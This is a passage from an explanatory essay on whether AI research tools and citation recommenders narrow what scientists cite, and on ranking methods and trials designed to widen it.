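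AI assistants may act more like a shared prior, a belief everyone holds before seeing any evidence. In Zollman's model, researchers start with independent random beliefs, so the chance that all four initially reject the new treatment is one in 16. For ten researchers it is about one in 1,000. If they all take their starting belief from one assistant that is equally likely to favour either treatment, the chance is one in two for a group of any size. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the chance falls to one in 20, which is slightly lower than for four independent researchers but far higher than for ten. Once everyone has rejected the treatment, changing who talks to whom makes no difference, because there are no results to share. The danger is smaller in practice because researchers also have their own opinions, but consulting a second assistant may not help much, since language models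 tend to favour the same papers.

Citation counts create another problem because they show what other authors cited but not why. Zollman explains in a review how economists study this with a game. A bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles, and each player in turn privately draws three and announces a guess about which colour is more common. If the first player says red, they must have drawn at least two reds. A second player with two blues and one red can infer that the two draws together contain at least as many reds as blues, so they may also say red. Later players with similar draws reason the same way, and nobody learns about their blue marbles. The group can settle on the wrong colour even if all its draws together point to the right one. Experiments largely confirm this, although some players trust their own marbles, which helps later players.

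A reader who trusts a paper because it has 500 citations may be making the same mistake if most of the citing authors cited it because others had. Unlike the players, the reader can open the paper and check.

Sharing conclusions can also help. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated two groups of chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen. One group could observe only how much gas burning materials took up, and the other only how their mass changed, the decisive evidence for oxygen. The gas group still favoured phlogiston when the groups shared only their predictions under each theory, but both groups chose oxygen when they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory. A recommender that spreads a field's conclusions therefore helps if they rest on evidence its users haven't seen, but does harm if they rest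 mostly on each other.

### Canons that stop changing

Simulations can't show whether real fields have got stuck. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 241 subjects. They expected fields that publish more papers each year to be more likely to get stuck, for two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, and when too many new ideas appear at once, none may get enough attention. The second reason is an argument for concentrating attention on promising new papers instead of old ones.

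| Measure | Smaller field | Larger field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to the top 1% of papers, electrical engineering | 8.6% (10,000 papers a year) | 16.7% (100,000 papers a year) |
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 (1,000 papers a year) | 0.74 (100,000 papers a year) |
| Share of new papers that count as disruptive | 49% (1,000 papers a year) | 13% (100,000 papers a year) |

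A paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the older works it built on. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year. New papers were also less likely to reach the top 0.1% than in smaller fields. Those that reached it usually did so within a year, too quickly for readers to have discovered them gradually through other papers' reference lists.

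Fields usually grow as they age, so age could explain these patterns instead of size. Researchers in a young field may try many ideas until they find a good foundation, which then attracts more researchers. Chu and Evans test this explanation in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After they controlled for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers still raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also found that individual researchers in electrical engineering cited the top 0.1% of papers more often when the field was larger, by about two percentage points for each tenfold increase. Because this change occurred within the same researchers, it is less likely that a new generation with different habits caused it. But Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

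Some of the pattern could also be statistical. Two papers that average five and six citations a year will often swap places by chance, while papers that average 500 and 600 almost never will. Rankings therefore become more stable as citations increase, even if readers behave as before. Similarly, longer reference lists make later authors more likely to cite at least one of a paper's sources, so fewer papers count as disruptive.

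When electrical engineering was a small field, the least-cited half of its papers received 43.7% of citations. This is possible only if most of the papers counted had about the same number of citations, presumably one each, so the figures seem to leave out uncited papers. As with Varga's data, that omission can make inequality appear to grow when citations become more plentiful.

A stable canon also doesn't prove that progress has slowed. Researchers may cite the same statistical method for 30 years because it works, and keep making discoveries with it. Chu and Evans concede that progress may now happen in specialties too small for their categories to capture. Their study gives stronger evidence that large fields have stable canons than that those canons hold back new ideas.

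### Monocultures of knowing

Researchers can cite a wide range of papers and still all approach a question the same way. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could make this more common. According to *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), Messeri and Crockett distinguish a monoculture of knowers, in which scientists share the same standpoint, from a monoculture of knowing, in which they use the same methods.

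Messeri and Crockett expect AI to favour quantitative methods that transfer easily between problems over methods that depend on local detail. Developers decide how a tool defines a question, which sources it consults and how it ranks the results. Users may adopt these choices without noticing, and come to believe they have explored every option when they have seen only those that suit the tool. Messeri and Crockett call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth".

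This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement. Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover fewer topics is consistent with this argument, but a narrower range of topics is not the same as a narrower range of methods.

Fazelpour and colleagues built a simulation to find out when shared AI advice does harm. Each research team makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular machine-learning method or animal model in developing a drug. The value of one decision can depend on others. Teams can experiment, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI system that gives every team the same advice on the computational decisions.

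The AI improved results only when teams relied on it moderately and could make the computational decisions more or less separately from their other decisions. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice that took each team's other decisions into account helped under a wider range of conditions. In a related simulation, *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. These results concern research strategies, but a similar problem may arise in literature searches if everyone starts with the top-ranked paper.

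### Knowledge collapse

Peterson's idea of "knowledge collapse" extends the worry from science to human knowledge in general. *Doom Researching* (2026) defines it as a progressive narrowing of the ideas in circulation once AI systems control access to knowledge on a large scale. Ideas can remain in libraries and still fall out of circulation if people stop encountering them.

The argument holds only if AI answers favour common ideas over rare ones and people use them in place of more varied sources, not just in addition. For the narrowing to continue, what people then write must also affect what later people and models learn. If any of these conditions is only weakly met, the narrowing may slow or stop.

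Ambition could also interrupt this concentration. As in Kitcher's example, someone who wants to make a discovery gains more from an idea that others have overlooked. The more researchers rely on the same AI answers, the more valuable other sources become to the few who still use them. But ambition has this effect only if those researchers can tell that the AI answers have left something out.

Qiu and colleagues looked for knowledge collapse in records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. *Doom Researching* quotes their finding of "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" after new versions came out. Diversity rose in some periods, so they describe the support for collapse as partial. The data also came from general use of GPT, so a drop in diversity may be largely unrelated to what scientists read. Researchers who showed signs of AI use cited slightly newer and less cited work, which is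 hard to reconcile with a general drift towards well-known ideas.

AI models can narrow in a similar way when developers repeatedly train them on AI-written text. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), researchers trained groups of models on their own output for ten rounds and found that performance declined less in more diverse groups. The experiment tested the models on a fixed set of data, not what users would learn from them.

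### When narrowing does harm

Narrowing is most harmful when a field has not yet tested its alternatives fairly. For example, authors' preference for citing the positive trials of a stroke drug matters a great deal while doctors are still deciding whether the drug works. If later trials had settled the question, everyone could cite the same trial with little harm, as lawyers do with a binding decision.

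The harm also depends on what a tool leaves out. If it tends to miss negative results or a rival theory, everyone who relies on it will be wrong in the same direction. More reading won't correct the error if all of it comes through the same tool.

Mistakes last longest when the neglected option stops producing evidence, as in Zollman's example. One good database search can recover a forgotten paper, but reviving an abandoned line of research is harder because it may take money, equipment and trained people. Keeping a neglected line of research going makes most sense in a large field, which can spare people for it. A small field may do better to concentrate on its best idea, and a doctor treating a patient has to act on the evidence available.

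A Gini coefficient measures none of these conditions. If ten papers receive most of a field's citations, someone has to read them to find out whether they include the strongest rival theory and the best evidence against the accepted one.

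## Can recommenders be built to widen what gets cited?

Mixing language models and telling them to ignore prestige have both had limited success. Developers can also change how a tool ranks papers and what it learns from, but the usual way of testing recommenders discourages this.

### Testing against past citations

Most developers test a citation recommender by hiding the references in published papers and checking how many of them the tool suggests. Färber and Jatowt surveyed 17 systems that recommend citations for a particular passage and found that developers had tested 15 of them this way. Färber and Jatowt knew of no user studies.

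Suppose an author cited five relevant papers. Tool A suggests three of them and two famous papers that have little to do with the subject. Tool B suggests two of them and three relevant papers that the author had never come across. Against the author's list, Tool A scores 60% and Tool B 40%. A developer who keeps the tool with the higher score will discard Tool B, although experts would approve all of its suggestions and only three of Tool A's.

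Some developers give partial credit for papers that other authors often cite alongside the hidden references. This could help Tool B if its three extra papers are fairly well known. But a paper that nobody has cited would still get no credit, however relevant it is.

### Leaving some places to chance

New web pages face a similar problem to new papers, because they need clicks to rank highly and a high rank to get clicks. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed giving them a few places at random:

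1. The search engine sets aside the matching pages that none of its monitored users has visited, and shuffles them.
2. It ranks the other pages by popularity as usual.
3. It fills each place in the results from the shuffled pages with a probability of 10%, and otherwise from the ranked ones.

The top result can stay fixed, since someone who searches for a university expects to see its home page first.

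The drawback is that each unseen page takes the place of one that users already like, and most new pages are not very good. In simulations of a community with 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, 10% randomness gave most of the benefit. Promoting only unseen pages worked better than promoting pages at random. Randomness did not help when users visited so many pages that they would have found the good ones anyway.

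Pandey and colleagues also tried a simpler version on 962 volunteers, who rated jokes and quotations on a website for 45 days. One randomly chosen group saw the jokes ranked strictly by popularity, while the other saw new jokes placed just below 20th place. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group, so including the new jokes seems to have improved the list.

This may not work as well for papers. People can judge a joke in seconds, but a paper takes much longer to read, and its first citations may take a year or more. In the meantime, a search engine would probably have to rely on clicks or downloads, which may favor papers with attractive titles. In the simulations, the benefit was also larger when new pages appeared slowly, because each one got more chances. In a database that adds thousands of papers a day, each paper could get very few.

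The random places would also have to be near the top. Färber and colleagues mention a study in which 65% of users clicked the first result that looked relevant without going through the whole list. Randomly promoting a paper to 15th place would do these users little harm, but they would rarely see it.

Dunivin and Smaldino suggest adding random noise to papers' popularity scores or giving popularity less weight. They would also let researchers adjust how much popularity, recency and relevance count in each search, perhaps by asking a language model for "less popular" papers. They have not tested these ideas, and they expect most people to ignore the controls.

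Readers can also undo the effect of a change in ranking. Researchers interviewed for *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023) used citation counts, venues and authors' reputations to filter long lists of results. Newcomers to a field may rely on citation counts more, because they don't yet recognise the authors' names. If a search engine moves an obscure paper up the list but shows "cited by 2" beneath it, many readers may still skip it.

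### Correcting for what authors saw

An author may leave out a paper because it is irrelevant or because they never saw it. A recommender that learns from reference lists treats both cases as evidence against the paper. Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed a way to account for this difference in *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*.

In one example, a machine-learning researcher has a 90% chance of seeing each machine-learning paper and a 60% chance of seeing each physics paper. The papers are equally relevant, and the researcher cites 80% of those they see.

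| Out of 100 papers in each field | Machine learning | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 90 | 60 |
| Cited | 72 | 48 |
| Uncited because unseen | 10 | 40 |
| Uncited after being seen | 18 | 12 |
| Citations divided by the chance of being seen | 80 | 80 |

A tool trained on citations alone would rate physics papers as less relevant. Dividing citations by the chance that a paper was seen removes the difference. The method also gives less weight to a physics paper's lack of citations, since most uncited physics papers were never seen.

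The error can grow if developers keep retraining the tool on the citations that its own recommendations produce. Gupta and colleagues derive a formula for this growth in a simplified model where authors can cite only what the tool recommends. With the numbers above, 60% of recommendations would go to machine learning after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. With the correction, the share would stay at 50%.

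However, the correction removes only the effect of unequal exposure, so a small real difference in relevance can still remove most physics papers from the recommendations. If the researcher would cite 80% of the machine-learning papers they saw but 70% of the physics papers, the same formula gives machine learning 79% of the recommendations after ten rounds, even with the correction.

Real citation data do not record which papers authors had seen, so Gupta and colleagues tested the correction on 41,600 real papers with simulated exposure and citations. With the correction, 82% to 83% of predicted citations were right, up from 67%, and the tool identified 63% to 66% of all relevant papers, up from 55%. This was a favourable test because the simulated exposure depended only on the papers' fields, as the method assumes.

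They also tested three versions of the correction on two real collections of 2.4 million and 1.3 million papers, where they could score recommendations only against the references authors had chosen. In the larger collection, the corrected tools' top 100 recommendations included 24.6% to 26.7% of those references, compared with 24.4% for the uncorrected tool. In the smaller one, they included 5.9% to 6.3%, compared with 6.3% for the uncorrected tool. With the correction, the recommendations that matched authors' references came from a slightly wider mix of fields.

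Gupta and colleagues reasonably call this comparable performance, since the correction aims to find papers that authors missed. But the correction did worse further down the list. In the larger collection, it lowered the average position of the papers that authors had cited by 8% to 28%.

The method also depends on a good estimate of exposure. If a developer thought the researcher had seen only 30% of the 100 physics papers, dividing 48 by 0.3 would give an impossible 160 papers that deserved a citation, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 48. The estimates in these tests varied by field but not by fame, so the tool could recommend papers from more fields while still favouring the best-known papers in each.

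### Re-ranking for variety

A developer can also keep the scoring unchanged and choose a more varied set from the highest-scoring papers. *Diversifying Citation Recommendations* (Küçüktunç, Saule and colleagues, 2012) compared ways to do this for theadvisor, a web service that suggests additions to a researcher's list of papers. The service follows citation links at random from the papers on the list and gives higher scores to papers it reaches more often. Papers linked to a high-scoring paper also tend to score highly, so the top results are often closely linked to each other.

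One solution is to recommend only papers that score higher than every paper they cite or are cited by, so that no two papers on the list cite each other. For lists of more than ten papers, this usually produced popular papers from unrelated fields. A computer scientist might get famous physics papers. If every user gets the same ones, users' lists become more alike, even though each list is more varied.

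Küçüktunç and colleagues therefore limited the search to the best-scoring candidates, such as the top 100 for a list of ten. On about 240 real queries, this limited search did well on their measures of both relevance and variety. A stricter method skipped any paper within two citation links of one already chosen. In lists of ten or more, over half of its suggestions fell outside the best-scoring group. Two other methods changed only 10% to 15% of the original list, so they added little variety.

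Küçüktunç and colleagues measured the relevance of the suggested papers by the service's own original scores, not by having people judge them. A good paper that the service had scored badly would therefore count as irrelevant. This measure has the same weakness as testing against past citations.

### Measuring variety without rewarding irrelevance

The physics example shows why developers need to measure relevance and variety separately, and count variety only among the relevant results. Here are three hypothetical tools that each return ten papers.

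| Tool | Relevant papers | Fields among all ten papers | Fields among the relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by citations | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds famous papers from other fields | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Adds related papers from other fields | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Users of the tool that adds famous papers would lose three relevant papers and gain no useful variety, although the tool looks the most varied in the third column. The tool that adds related papers loses one relevant paper and doubles the number of useful fields. That exchange might suit someone looking for a new research idea but not a doctor who needs the main trials of a drug.

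To judge relevance fairly, experts would need to rate the combined results of all the tools without knowing which tool found each paper. Tool B in the earlier example would then get credit for its three unfamiliar papers. Gupta and colleagues measured the variety of fields among correct recommendations only, but they counted a recommendation as correct only if the author had cited the paper.

### Looking for unfamiliar authors

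Portenoy, Radensky and colleagues (2021), in *Bursting Scientific Filter Bubbles*, asked researchers about Bridger, a tool that recommends authors instead of papers. Bridger extracts the tasks, methods and resources mentioned in computer scientists' abstracts and builds a profile of each author. It can then suggest people who work on similar tasks to the user, or only those among them whose methods differ most from the user's. The shared task is meant to keep the suggestions relevant while the different methods make them new.

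Portenoy and colleagues showed twenty computer scientists 12 suggested authors each. Eight came from the two versions of Bridger and four from Specter, a model trained partly on citation links to measure how similar papers are overall. The researchers hid the suggested authors' names and institutions, and left out each participant's past co-authors. Participants ticked the papers, topics, tasks, methods and resources that seemed both valuable and different from their own work.

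More participants preferred Bridger's suggestions overall. The researchers it suggested also shared fewer citations with the participants, published in different venues and were further from them in the co-author network. One participant who studied how people make decisions with AI found an author who applied graph theory to decisions, an approach the participant had not considered.

When Portenoy and colleagues counted only the ticks for papers, Specter did slightly better. They suggest that people find it hard to separate what is new in a paper from what is familiar, so they tick papers close to their own work. But this result matters most for citation, because authors cite papers, not lists of tasks.

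Some participants did not want to go further from their field. One dismissed a suggestion because it was "not really an NLP paper" (natural language processing). Another knew nothing about neuroscience and did not plan to learn about it. A third found the work interesting but thought it would be hard to make time for it. Even when a tool shows researchers distant work, they may need weeks to understand it.

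Bridger also excluded researchers with few papers, although newcomers might benefit most from it. Portenoy and colleagues did not follow the participants afterwards, so nobody knows whether they read or cited any of the authors they discovered.

### What search companies disclose

Outsiders can't easily tell whether commercial tools use any of these remedies, because companies keep their ranking formulas secret and Beel and Gipp's figures for Google Scholar date from 2008.

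A recommendation tool could favour famous papers even if the company running it truthfully says that its ranking formula ignores citation counts. Specter, which Semantic Scholar has used for recommendations, learned from citation links as well as text. Portenoy and colleagues warn that this may lead it to favour highly cited papers.

Checking a tool's results is therefore more useful than asking about its formula. Tranfield and Caldwell (2024), in *Navigating Machine-Driven Research Landscapes*, set out to compare the format, relevance and uniqueness of results from Scite, Elicit, SciSpace and Epsilon. Measuring uniqueness can show whether the tools return different papers, but not whether each one favours popular papers. Di Febo and colleagues compared citation counts, but only for research on one pacemaker treatment, so someone would need to repeat this across many subjects.

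### A trial of different rankings

The most useful test would randomly assign researchers to tools with different rankings, then track what they cite. No published trial seems to have done this. The nearest is probably *From Who You Know to What You Read* (2022), which describes an experiment with emails that recommended papers. Some readers got ordinary emails, and others got emails that also mentioned their connections to the papers' authors. The second group clicked more. But the experiment didn't vary the ranking, and clicks don't show what readers later cited.

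Most randomised studies of citation, such as the TrendMD and open-access trials, have put papers rather than readers into treatment and control groups, so they can't show whether a tool makes its users' reference lists more alike.

However, researchers can follow individuals' citations after exposure. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined people whom journals had invited to review a paper. Who saw an invitation was partly a matter of chance, because people pay different amounts of attention to email at weekends, and the study made use of this. Those who saw the paper's details later cited its corresponding author 0.021 to 0.029 more times a year. That is one extra citation a year for every 35 to 47 people, so a trial of search rankings might need thousands of participants.

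A trial of that size is feasible. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tracked over 45,000 authors and sent them AI-written feedback on a random half of their 31,020 preprints. The feedback increased revisions by 12.55%, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The researchers also collected the authors' later papers for a year to look for signs of AI use. Those papers would have included reference lists, but the researchers did not examine them.

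A trial could recruit 20 research teams in each of 50 narrow topics and, within each topic, give half the teams the usual search ranking and half a ranking that gives popularity less weight. Everyone on a team would get the same ranking, so that co-authors with different rankings would not contribute to the same reference list. A browser extension could reorder the results of the search engines participants already use, so the trial would not need a search company's help.

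After two or three years, the researchers could compare the age, citation counts and fields of the works each team had cited, and count the references each pair of teams shared. Ten teams form 45 pairs, so the 50 topics would provide 2,250 pairs for each ranking. If teams with the new ranking shared fewer references than teams with the usual one, the ranking would be the likely cause, because it had been assigned at random.

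Experts would still have to rate a sample of the references without knowing which ranking the team had used, because a tool could also reduce the overlap by giving every team different, irrelevant papers.
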